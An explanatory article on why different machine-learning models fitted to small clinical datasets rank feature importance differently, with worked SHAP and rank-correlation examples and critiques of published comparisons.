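# Why tree ensembles, gradient boosting and neural networks disagree about feature importance on small clinical datasets

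## What is compared when two models rank the same patient data?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of an outcome, such as a haemorrhage or a relapse, from measurements the clinic already holds. In machine learning, a computer fits the model to past patients' records, and the result is often too complicated for anyone to see how it uses its inputs. Researchers therefore tend to publish a ranking of the model's features, which are recorded measurements or attributes of a patient, such as age or a liver enzyme. The ranking is by feature importance, a number for how much the model depends on each feature. Two kinds of model fitted to the same patients often produce different rankings, even when they predict about equally well. Four things contribute to the difference: measurements that carry overlapping information, the shapes of relationship between features and outcome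 that each kind of model can fit, the choice of importance measure, and the small number of patients in most clinical datasets.

Placenta previa, in which the placenta covers the outlet of the womb, raises the risk of heavy bleeding after a caesarean section. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of An Interpretable Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model*, fitted 11 models to the records of 403 women with the condition, 112 of whom bled heavily, and tested the models on 174 more. Statistical screening had left five features: the ultrasound grade of placental invasion (how deeply the placenta appears to have grown into the wall of the womb) and four blood test results, which were D-dimer (a marker of clotting), neutrophil count, platelet count and prothrombin time (how long the blood takes to clot). The three best models were a neural network, a gradient boosting model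 and a support vector machine, which separates two groups of patients with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The table ranks the features in each model by SHAP, an importance measure that divides each prediction among the features.

| Rank | Neural network | Support vector machine | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ultrasound grade | Ultrasound grade | D-dimer |
| 2 | Neutrophils | D-dimer | Ultrasound grade |
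| 3 | Prothrombin time | Neutrophils | Neutrophils |
| 4 | D-dimer | Prothrombin time | Prothrombin time |
| 5 | Platelets | Platelets | Platelets |
| Test AUC | 0.868 | 0.877 | 0.880 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman who bled heavily than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The three values are practically the same. The 95% interval is 0.80 to 0.93 for the network and 0.82 to 0.94 for boosting. Yet D-dimer ranks first in one model and fourth in another. Li and colleagues based their discussion on the boosting model, whose AUC was 0.003 higher than the support vector machine's. If they had chosen the network, their list of leading predictors would have started with the ultrasound grade and put D-dimer near the bottom. Statisticians call all the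 models that come this close to the best one a Rashomon set.

### How small the datasets are

A dataset of 403 patients is small for machine learning but ordinary for clinical prediction. "Small" here means roughly 50 to 1,000 patients, often with only tens who had the outcome. *Clinical Prediction Models for Contact X‐Ray Brachytherapy in Managing Rectal Cancers*, a scoping review, found a median of 229 patients and 57.5 outcome events per study. Half of the studies had fewer than ten events per variable. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review of models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy, found a wider range, from 75 to 3,203 patients and from 10 to 608 events.

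Models often come close to tying in accuracy on datasets this small. A study of coronary artery disease, *Association and limited incremental discrimination of the systemic coagulation-inflammation index*, had 356 usable records with 130 events. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the training patients for testing, the mean AUC was 0.724 for logistic regression, 0.738 for a random forest and 0.720 for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The researchers then computed SHAP for the random forest because it had the best cross-validated AUC of the tree-based models, so readers saw its feature ranking instead of XGBoost's because of a difference of 0.018.

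Methodological studies lean on a few public datasets, since anyone can download them and repeat the analysis.

| Dataset | Patients | Features | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI hepatitis C | 615 | 12 | 75 with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 212 with a malignant tumour |
| Pima diabetes | 768 (392 complete) | 8 | 268 with diabetes (130 among the complete records) |
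| Heart failure | 299 | 12 | 96 who died during follow-up |

The total number of records can make a dataset seem more informative than it is. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *HCV data* (2020) includes both hepatitis C patients and blood donors. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, counted 540 donors, 24 patients with hepatitis, 21 with fibrosis and 30 with cirrhosis. A model of fibrosis therefore has only 21 cases to learn from among 615 people. In the Pima table, many records contain a zero where a measurement is missing, and some researchers drop those records. The smallest of the four datasets, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Failure Clinical Records*, contains follow-up data on 299 patients who already had heart failure.

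### The models

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no cuts. The fitting program tries every possible cut on every feature, keeps the one that best separates patients with the outcome from those without it, and repeats the search within each resulting group until the groups are small or uniform. Programs often measure how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with the outcome. It is zero when everyone in the group had the outcome or no one did.

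We can work through the first step by hand using the counts that Li and colleagues published. Among all 403 women, p is 0.278, which makes the impurity 0.401. Separating women with no sign of invasion from women with any sign lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.372. A cut one grade higher, which separates the 156 women with the two deepest grades from the other 247, lowers it to 0.343, so the program would choose the second of these two cuts. If the tree stopped there, its prediction for a new patient would be the share of training patients on her side of the cut who bled heavily, which is 49% for the two deepest grades and 14% for the rest.

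A single tree can change considerably when a few patients in the dataset change. A random forest averages many trees, often hundreds, and deliberately makes them differ. Each tree is grown on its own sample of the patients, drawn with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about a third are left out. At every split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features, so it can choose weaker features when the strongest one is not in the subset.

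Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and adds their outputs together instead of averaging them. It starts with the same prediction for every patient, computes each patient's error, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the current prediction, and repeats the process with the remaining errors. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used implementations. A boosted model is technically a tree ensemble too, but when "tree ensembles" are listed separately from gradient boosting, the term mainly refers to random forests.

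A small neural network typically has a few dozen units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features, using its own weights, and passes it through a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. A final unit combines the results into one probability. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error on the training patients, so different starting weights can lead to different networks. The features also need to be put on a common scale before training, or a platelet count of 200 would dominate a prothrombin time of 13 seconds.

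Such a network can easily have more adjustable parameters than there are patients. ScaDS's *Explainability of ML Models with SHAP*, a teaching notebook from a German data science centre, fits a network with 100 units and ten input features to data from 353 people with diabetes. The network has 1,201 parameters. On 89 other patients, it still classified 64 correctly, compared with 65 for a random forest.

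Many studies add logistic regression as a linear reference. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the products and converts the total into a probability. One more unit of D-dimer therefore shifts the predicted log-odds of bleeding by the same amount, regardless of the starting D-dimer level or the other features. Alalawi included it as a linear reference alongside a random forest, two boosted models and a support vector machine.

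### Three importance measures

Impurity reduction, also known as Gini importance, credits a feature with the drop in impurity each time a tree splits on it, weighted by the share of patients who reach the split. The feature's importance is the total over all its splits, averaged over the trees. In the bleeding example, the first split alone would add 0.059 to the ultrasound grade's total. The measure exists only for tree-based models. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the size of the standardised coefficients serves the same purpose in logistic regression.

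Permutation importance works on any fitted model. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the patients and records how far the model's performance falls. If shuffling D-dimer lowers the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, D-dimer's permutation importance is 0.08. SHAP also works on any model, but a SHAP value is the share of one patient's prediction credited to one feature, regardless of whether the prediction is correct.

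The measures have different biases and need not agree even on a single model, so an importance ranking means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. In *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, a study of blood clots in hospital patients, logistic regression and XGBoost had the same top five features, and both ranked the presence of a central line (a catheter in a large vein) first. The random forest's top ten did not include it. The researchers suspected that this was because importance was computed differently for the forest. They may well be right, but the comparison changed both the model and the measure, so it cannot separate their effects.

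### A SHAP value by hand

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among the members of a team. The features take the place of the members and the prediction takes the place of the payout. Suppose that a model has d features, that N is the set of all of them, and that S is any subset. Write v(S) for the model's average prediction when the features in S keep the patient's own values and the remaining features take their values from other patients. Those other patients are the background data. As Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, stress, the choice of background data is part of the definition, so that a different background gives a different target value. The credit for feature j is

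$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature j becomes known after the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The formula therefore averages the change over all orderings.

An invented model has two yes-or-no features, raised D-dimer and placental invasion. It predicts a 10% risk of heavy bleeding for a woman with neither, 20% with raised D-dimer alone, 30% with invasion alone and 60% with both. Of the four women in the background data, two have neither feature, one has only raised D-dimer and one has only invasion. The patient has both features.

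- With nothing known about her, the prediction is the average over the background women, (10 + 10 + 20 + 30)/4 = 17.5%.
- With only her D-dimer known, the four women supply the ultrasound result in turn. Three of them have no invasion and one has, which gives (20 + 20 + 20 + 60)/4 = 30%.
- With only her ultrasound known, the same procedure gives (30 + 30 + 30 + 60)/4 = 37.5%.
- With both known, the prediction is 60%.

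D-dimer adds 12.5 percentage points if it comes first (from 17.5 to 30) and 22.5 if it comes second (from 37.5 to 60). Its SHAP value is the average, 17.5 points. Invasion adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 25. The two SHAP values add up to 42.5 points, the gap between her 60% and the starting 17.5%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this property completeness.

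Suppose a second model predicts 40% for raised D-dimer alone and 20% for invasion alone, but still predicts 10% with neither sign and 60% with both. The same arithmetic gives D-dimer 27.5 points and invasion 12.5. The woman's predicted risk is unchanged, but the order of her two features has reversed. This happens because SHAP values also depend on the predictions for patients who have only one of the signs, and the two models disagree about those patients.

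Two features have four subsets, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Explainers, the algorithms that compute importances from a trained model, therefore take shortcuts. TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees, while KernelSHAP estimates the values for any model from a sample of subsets.

### From patients to a ranking

A SHAP value measures how much one feature contributes to a model's prediction for one patient. To rank features across a whole dataset, researchers usually average the absolute values over all patients, which gives the mean absolute SHAP. If they kept the signs, a feature that raised the predicted risk by 20 points for half the patients and lowered it by 20 points for the other half would average zero.

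Averaging can give a low rank to a feature that matters greatly for a few patients, which clinicians may not expect. Imagine a rare finding that moves the prediction by 40 points in five patients out of a hundred and by 2 points in the rest. Its mean absolute SHAP is 3.9 points. A routine measurement that moves every prediction by 5 points ranks above it, even though the rare finding matters most for the five patients who have it. The ranking therefore also depends on which patients the analyst includes in the average. Alalawi kept this set constant by explaining all five models on the same 50 test patients.

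### Measuring agreement between rankings

Spearman correlation is the usual summary of how alike two rankings are. It equals 1 when the order is the same, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n features without ties the formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where each d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The neural network and the boosting model of Li and colleagues give the following sum.

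| Feature | Rank, neural network | Rank, gradient boosting | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound grade | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neutrophils | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Prothrombin time | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D-dimer | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Platelets | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(5 × 24) = 0.4. D-dimer accounts for 9 of the 12 because it moves up three places, which shifts three other features down one place each.

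Top-k overlap counts the features that appear in the top k of both lists and ignores lower ranks. With k = 3, the network has the ultrasound grade, neutrophils and prothrombin time, and the boosting model has D-dimer, the ultrasound grade and neutrophils, so they share two of three. Many papers instead report a Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, which here is 2/4 = 0.5. The two measures are easy to confuse, and the Jaccard index is always lower unless the top-k lists match completely or not at all. *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (2026) measures agreement between its models by both a top-10 Jaccard index and Spearman correlation, which is good practice because the two can give different results.

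They disagree even on five features. Hwang and colleagues use a third measure, rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap at depths one, two, three and so on, giving the most weight to the top of the list. The next table shows all three measures for the rankings from Li and colleagues, using the weights that Hwang and colleagues propose for rank-biased overlap.

| Pair of models | Spearman | Shared in top 3 | Same first feature | Rank-biased overlap |
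|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and support vector machine | 0.7 | 2 | Yes | 0.88 |
| Network and boosting | 0.4 | 2 | No | 0.68 |
| Support vector machine and boosting | 0.9 | 3 | No | 0.80 |

The support vector machine resembles the boosting model most by Spearman correlation, but it resembles the network most by rank-biased overlap because both rank the same feature first. Spearman correlation treats all positions alike, so swapping the first two features lowers it by 0.1, as does swapping the last two. Rank-biased overlap drops to 0.80 when the first two are swapped, but only to 0.97 when the last two are.

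Many swaps in rank don't matter. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Multi-Algorithm R Shiny Application for Predictive Modeling and Analytics*, which compares models that detect Alzheimer's disease from handwriting, the neural network's second and third features score 98.61 and 98.58 on a scale where the first scores 100, so it makes no difference which comes second. Swaps between near-duplicate measurements are also unimportant. The Wisconsin data record the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei in a sample, which have a correlation of 0.98. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that their order flipped in 48% of comparisons among 50 models, close to the 50% expected by chance. A pathologist would learn from either order that large nuclei matter.

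In a long list of features, trivial swaps alone can lower the correlation between two rankings. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) gives a non-medical example with 47 features. When the researchers retrained the same tree-based model from different random seeds, the Spearman correlation between its SHAP rankings averaged only 0.76 to 0.79. They attributed this to the many features with importance near zero, whose order is mostly noise. Different models also disagreed about the top features. Their average top-5 Jaccard index was 0.44, or about three shared features out of five, and one pair of models shared only one.

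A high correlation between two rankings can hide an important disagreement. The rankings from the support vector machine and the boosting model have a correlation of 0.9, but one puts an ultrasound finding first and the other a blood test. A hospital that used the top-ranked feature to decide what to check before surgery would act differently depending on the model. Whether this should worry the hospital depends on the gap between the two features' importance values. If the values are almost equal, the sensible reading is that both features matter and their order is arbitrary. If each model gives its top feature twice the importance of the other, the models disagree about something a clinician would want to know.

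## How far do the rankings differ on real clinical data?

Few clinical papers measure how similar the feature rankings of several models are. Alalawi did so in July 2026 with the hepatitis C data, in which 75 of the 615 people had liver disease. Five models sorted people into four groups: blood donors, hepatitis, fibrosis and cirrhosis. Each model classified 94% or 95% of the 123 people in the test set correctly, although labeling everyone a donor would have been correct for 88%. The table shows each model's top five features by mean absolute SHAP.

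| Rank | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AST | AST | AST | AST | AST |
| 2 | GGT | CHE | ALP | ALP | GGT |
| 3 | CHE | ALP | CHE | ALB | PROT |
| 4 | BIL | GGT | GGT | CHE | CHE |
| 5 | ALP | BIL | BIL | GGT | ALP |

AST, ALP and GGT are enzymes whose blood levels can rise with damage to the liver or bile ducts. CHE is cholinesterase, which liver cells make, so its level falls as those cells die. BIL, ALB and PROT are bilirubin, albumin and total protein.

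AST ranked first in all five models. Across all 12 features, the rankings from the three tree-based models had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with one another. Their correlations with the logistic regression ranking were lower, at 0.62 to 0.64, and those with the support vector machine ranking were lowest, at 0.52 to 0.57.

The models agree more on the top features than those lower figures suggest. Any two of the five models share at least four of their top five features. For logistic regression and LightGBM, which have a correlation of 0.636, the squared rank differences add up to 104, and the four features in both top fives contribute only 2. The rest comes from albumin (third in logistic regression, below fifth in LightGBM), bilirubin, and six features that neither model placed in its top five. A clinician who reads only the first few names would notice little disagreement beyond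 albumin.

High correlations between overall rankings can also hide disagreement within individual groups. Alalawi's overall ranking averages SHAP values over the four groups, and the tree-based models differ more when each group is ranked separately. Despite overall correlations above 0.92, the random forest and the boosted models had different top markers for at least two of the three disease stages. For cirrhosis, the top marker was cholinesterase in XGBoost and LightGBM but AST in the random forest. For hepatitis, it was ALP in both boosted models and again AST in the random forest.

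### How much weight the hepatitis figures can bear

Alalawi kept the models' settings fixed, almost all at the software's defaults, and argued that any differences between the models' rankings must therefore come from their architecture. That claims too much, because default settings don't make models equally flexible, and a support vector machine in particular can behave quite differently after tuning.

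The explainers differed too. Alalawi used TreeSHAP for the three tree-based models and KernelSHAP, with 30 representative background points, for logistic regression and the support vector machine, so the two groups of models that disagree most also had different explainers. The units seem to vary as well. LightGBM's SHAP values for hepatitis run from about −3 to +3, so they must be changes in log-odds, whereas the forest's values are small enough to be changes in probability. The units probably matter little here, since the forest still agreed closely with the boosted models. The effect of the explainer is harder to rule out. KernelSHAP needed 102 seconds for the support vector machine, so running it on the random forest as well would have been a quick way to test whether the explainer contributed to the disagreement.

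All the rankings come from one split of the data and from explanations of the models' predictions for 50 people. The test set contained 15 people with liver disease, so if the 50 had the same mix, about six of them had liver disease. The training set contained 17 real cases of fibrosis. Alalawi used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones, to raise the number of fibrosis cases to 432, the number of donors, but the information still came from 17 people. Alalawi repeated the cross-validation with five random seeds, which rechecked the models' accuracy but not their feature rankings.

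The correlations are also imprecise because each compares rankings of only 12 features. If two such rankings were unrelated, their correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.30. The correlations between the support vector machine and the trees are less than two standard deviations above zero, and the gap between 0.57 and 0.62 is weak evidence of a real difference. The broad pattern, in which tree-based models resemble one another more than they resemble the other two models, is more believable than any single correlation. The study did not include a neural network.

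### A comparison across 24 datasets

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether the same pattern holds more widely. "Hypothesis class" is the paper's term for a model class. Only three of its 24 public datasets are medical, covering diabetes (768 people), breast cancer (699) and heart disease (303). The others cover subjects such as credit scoring, spam, mushrooms and chess endgames.

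Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression on each dataset, with default settings and three random seeds. Thackshanaramana then kept only the 9,351 test cases (about 68%) to which all five models gave the same yes-or-no label, and compared SHAP values between each of the ten pairs of models on every case, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

The average correlation was 0.71 to 0.73 among the three boosting variants, about 0.60 between the random forest and the boosting variants, and about 0.41 between logistic regression and the four tree-based models. Replacing logistic regression with other linear models barely changed the result. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons, and the two models differed on at least one of their top three features in 76.8%.

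These correlations are lower than Alalawi's, but the two studies measured different things. Alalawi ranked features by mean absolute SHAP over 50 people, which smooths out much of the variation between individuals. Thackshanaramana correlated the signed SHAP values for one case at a time. A normal blood result that sharply lowers a patient's predicted risk would rank near the top by Alalawi's method and at the very bottom by Thackshanaramana's. Only the order of the model pairs, not the size of the correlations, can be compared between the studies.

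Agreement also varied widely between datasets. The correlation was below 0.5 in more than 60% of comparisons on a collection of short texts with 856 features, and in about 12% on banknote measurements with four features. Logistic regression agreed with trees significantly less than trees agreed with one another in 23 of the 24 datasets. That pattern is dependable, but a hospital with 300 patients and a dozen blood tests could not use the average to predict how much its own models would disagree.

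### Same label, different risk

Restricting the comparison to cases with equal labels doesn't ensure that the models differ only in their explanations, because two models can label a patient the same way and still predict very different risks. Suppose the average prediction is 30% and the cut-off is 50%. If one model gives a patient a risk of 51% and another gives her 95%, both models classify her as positive, but her SHAP values have to add up to 21 percentage points in the first model and 65 in the second. If most of the extra 44 points go to one or two features, the feature ranking can change. Some of what the study counts as disagreement between explanations may therefore be disagreement between predictions.

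Thackshanaramana defines two models as prediction-equivalent when they give the same label to every case in a dataset. The models here shared labels on about two-thirds of cases, so they generally don't meet that definition. Average accuracy was 79.2% for logistic regression and 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models. Logistic regression may have fit some of the datasets less well, which could explain part of the gap between linear and tree-based rankings. The filter also removed the cases on which the models disagreed, where explanations probably differ most. It may therefore bias the figures in either direction. Comparing cases with nearly equal predicted risks would have been a better test.

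### What the controls rule out

In the central control, Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost with logistic regression and with a second XGBoost model that had a different random seed, using identical training and test cases on 20 datasets. Agreement averaged 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression, and exactly 1.000, with a standard deviation of zero, between the two XGBoost models. Thackshanaramana concluded that training variance explains none of the gap.

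The control scored exactly 1.000 on every dataset, which is suspicious. It probably compared models with their own duplicates. XGBoost makes random choices only when the user sets it to train each tree on a random subset of the patients or features, and by default it uses all of them. With default settings and the same training cases, a different seed therefore produces an identical model with identical SHAP values. Logistic regression also scored 1.000 against itself, as expected, because its fitting problem has a single best solution.

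XGBoost rankings do change when training involves randomness. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, 50 XGBoost models of breast cancer data repeatedly swapped the order of the perimeter and area of cell nuclei. Three other pairs of near-duplicate measurements changed order in 28% to 42% of comparisons. Even when changing the seed affects the model, it doesn't show how the rankings would differ with other patients, which is the variation that matters most to a small clinical study. Fixing the data split removes that variation from the experiment.

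A more convincing control tests whether the disagreement comes from KernelSHAP's sampling, which can give slightly different values each time it runs on the same model. Thackshanaramana measured this variance at 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models, so sampling noise explains very little of the disagreement. The control doesn't cover systematic differences between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, and this study too used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression.

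The study repeated the comparison with LIME, which treats every kind of model the same way by fitting a simple linear model around each case and reporting its coefficients. On five of the datasets, including the diabetes data, trees agreed with one another at 0.658 and with logistic regression at 0.580. The gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the 0.261 found with SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which make all models look more alike. That is plausible, but the use of two different SHAP explainers could also have widened the SHAP gap. Only running KernelSHAP on the trees could separate the two explanations.

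The gap between trees and linear models is still probably real. The three boosting programs differ in how they grow and penalise trees, yet their agreement was above 0.7 with one another and only about 0.4 with logistic regression. Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem that attributes the gap to interactions between features. The XGBoost control does not establish how much of the gap would remain after allowing for ordinary training noise.

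### Do neural networks form a class of their own?

Another experiment in the same study added neural networks. It compared trees (XGBoost and random forests), linear models (logistic regression and the closely related ridge) and small networks, again by the correlation between their SHAP values.

| Pair | Mean correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
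| Tree with tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network with network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear with tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network with tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear with network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Agreement between networks and trees was 0.509, only slightly lower than the 0.552 between networks. Retraining a network changed the explanation almost as much as replacing it with a tree ensemble did. Because much of the disagreement also occurs between two networks, the 0.509 alone doesn't show that networks and trees rely on quite different features. A researcher who fits one network and one random forest cannot tell from their rankings whether a difference comes from the model class or from the network's random starting weights.

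We can get a rough idea of how much is left after allowing for this instability. A standard correction in statistics divides the correlation between two noisy measurements by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, that is, of the correlation each has with a repeat of itself. For networks and trees this gives

$$\frac{0.509}{\sqrt{0.552\times 0.717}}\approx 0.81$$

The same calculation gives 0.75 for networks and linear models and 0.68 for trees and linear models. By these figures, the typical ranking from many networks would be closer to that from many tree models than to that from linear models, even though all three pairs have nearly the same values in the uncorrected table. The correction is crude here because it treats every difference between a random forest and XGBoost as noise and uses averages over very different datasets.

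Small differences between the figures in the table are also not very reliable. Thackshanaramana's three experiments put the agreement between trees and linear models at 0.41, 0.37 and 0.53. These results vary by 0.16 for nearly the same comparison, so we can't conclude much from a difference of 0.04. Thackshanaramana calls the low agreement between networks a limitation of the theory and suspects that the way networks learn is a second source of instability.

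Research outside medicine supports that suspicion. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, the average top-5 Jaccard index between two retrained copies of the same model was 0.80 for a boosted model, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a basic neural network. The neural network's figure was lower than the study's average between different models, though that comparison used rankings averaged over many seeds, which would have removed much of the noise. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a similar contrast on gene data. Changing only the seed of a deep network produced a minority of models whose explanations had reversed signs, while changing the seed of a boosted ensemble left one dominant explanation.

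*On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026), also not a medical study, reports a larger gap. A neural network's mean absolute SHAP ranking correlated with those of two boosted models at only 0.18 to 0.24 on one dataset, while the boosted models correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83. Attributing such a gap to the model class would require knowing how well the network's ranking agrees with that of a retrained copy.

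### Networks on medical records

There is little evidence on neural networks from patient data, and most of it comes from studies with a different main purpose. In the placenta previa study described earlier, the rankings from a neural network and a boosted model had a correlation of 0.4. With only five features, however, two unrelated rankings can quite easily reach 0.4 by chance.

In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) fitted a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network to records from a long-running Alzheimer's study to distinguish between healthy participants, those with mild impairment and those with dementia. The models' accuracies were 92%, 93% and 91% respectively. All three ranked the same feature first by mean absolute SHAP, a dementia rating based on interviews with the patient and a care partner. Its top rank is unsurprising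 because such a rating measures much the same thing as the diagnosis. The three rankings differed below first place.

Lin and Fukuyama trained the models on different patients, a common flaw in comparisons that use clinical data. XGBoost can handle missing values and the network could not, so they trained the tree-based models on 70% of 2,422 patients and the network on 70% of the 737 with complete records. People with complete records may well differ from people who missed a scan or a test. The network also had fewer than a third as many training patients, and the researchers explained its predictions on a different group. Any of these differences could change the feature rankings even if the model class had no effect. A fairer design would have fitted XGBoost to the 737 complete records as well.

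Neural networks sometimes rank features almost exactly as other models do. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* reports a correlation of 0.96 between the SHAP rankings of a neural network and logistic regression over 11 features. The rankings differ only in three swaps between neighbouring features. The wide range of the network's importance values, from 1.94 for hip angle on landing to less than 0.1 for body mass and years of training, helps explain the agreement. With differences that large, most features keep their places even if the models fit them somewhat differently. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 50 samples, as Alalawi did.

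The top features also matched in *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters*, where both the neural network's SHAP values and the logistic regression's coefficients were high for albumin and two blood markers of inflammation. But the network correctly identified only 37.6% of the patients without the condition, and the other four deep learning models gave nearly every patient the same prediction. The match would be stronger evidence if the network had predicted well. The comparison also used a different importance measure for each model.

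At the other extreme is the Alzheimer's study based on handwriting, *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Multi-Algorithm R Shiny Application for Predictive Modeling and Analytics*. Its random forest, gradient boosting model, XGBoost model and neural network each ranked a different feature first. Some of the disagreement is trivial, because the top features for gradient boosting and XGBoost were both the time the pen spent in the air, measured in two consecutive writing tasks. The neural network's ranking was the most unusual, with high places for acceleration and the number of times the pen touched the paper, which had little importance in the other models.

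In clinical data, agreement between a network and another model ranges from near-perfect to almost none, and the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Of these studies, only the one on placenta previa gives a rank correlation between a network and a tree-based model for a small group of patients. The correlation is 0.4, and it comes from a single trained network. Whether networks and tree ensembles rank clinical features differently because they are different classes of model remains largely untested on datasets this small. According to Hwang and colleagues, retraining generally causes more disagreement on smaller datasets, which is another reason to compare networks with one another before comparing them with tree ensembles.

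### Clinical comparisons without networks

There is more evidence on tree-based and linear models. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree, logistic regression, LightGBM and a support vector machine to recognise people who had had a heart attack. They used ten features of 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The four models had similar accuracy, but body mass index ranked third in LightGBM, seventh in the support vector machine and last in both the decision tree and logistic regression.

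Salih and colleagues write that the four models agree on the three most informative features and vary only below that. Their own example contradicts this, because body mass index ranks third in LightGBM but last in the decision tree and logistic regression. Its last place in the decision tree means little, since five of that tree's ten features had SHAP values near zero and their order is close to arbitrary. The difference between LightGBM and logistic regression is more interesting. The researchers note that body mass index overlaps with high cholesterol and other features in the data, and a model can assign a feature little importance when another one already carries the same information.

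The UCI heart failure data show a similar split between trees and a linear model. *A Unified Framework for Survival Prediction* used versions of the models that predict the time until death and averaged the importance values over five folds of the 299 patients. Gradient boosting and a random survival forest both gave the most importance to serum creatinine (a marker of kidney function), ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps with each beat) and age. The linear model, whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to zero, gave the most to high blood pressure, creatinine and anaemia. Only creatinine is in both lists, though a cardiologist would expect ejection fraction to be among the linear model's leading predictors of death too.

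Tree ensembles and linear models can also rank features similarly. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk* computed SHAP for every model and found that the results for logistic regression correlated at 0.88 with those for XGBoost and at 0.69 with those for a random forest. The top six features were the same in all three models. Many of the features are yes-or-no findings on an ultrasound scan, such as tiny calcium deposits or an irregular margin. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, so it cannot have a curved effect that a tree would capture and a straight line would miss, which may be why the models differed less. The study also ranked the logistic regression features by their standardised coefficients, and this ranking correlated with the model's SHAP ranking at 0.85. Changing the measure on one model therefore had about as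 much effect as changing from logistic regression to XGBoost.

Boosted models tend to agree well with one another on patient data. *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* reports a correlation of 0.978 between XGBoost and CatBoost, and *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* reports agreement of 0.84 to 0.95 among three boosted models. Random forests agree with boosted models less consistently. Alalawi found agreement of 0.92 or more between them, but in *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, a forest agreed with XGBoost at 0.82 and with LightGBM at only 0.67.

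The table brings the figures together. The numbers in the last column are Spearman correlations.

| Study | Patients or data | Models | Importance measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alalawi | 615, hepatitis C and donors | Random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM | Mean absolute SHAP | 0.92–0.96 |
| | | Trees with logistic regression | | 0.62–0.64 |
| | | Trees with support vector machine | | 0.52–0.57 |
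| Thackshanaramana | 24 datasets, 3 of them medical | Boosting variants | SHAP values, case by case | 0.71–0.73 |
| | | Boosting with random forest | | 0.59–0.61 |
| | | Trees with logistic regression | | 0.40–0.43 |
| | | Networks with trees | | 0.51 |
| | | Networks with networks | | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues | 403, placenta previa | Network with gradient boosting | SHAP | 0.4 |
| *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* | Adolescent athletes | Network with logistic regression | Mean absolute SHAP | 0.96 |
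| Lin and Fukuyama | 2,422 for trees, 737 for network, Alzheimer's disease | Decision tree, XGBoost, network | Mean absolute SHAP | Same first feature, then different |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,500, heart attack | Decision tree, logistic regression, LightGBM, support vector machine | SHAP | Body mass index ranks 3rd to 10th |
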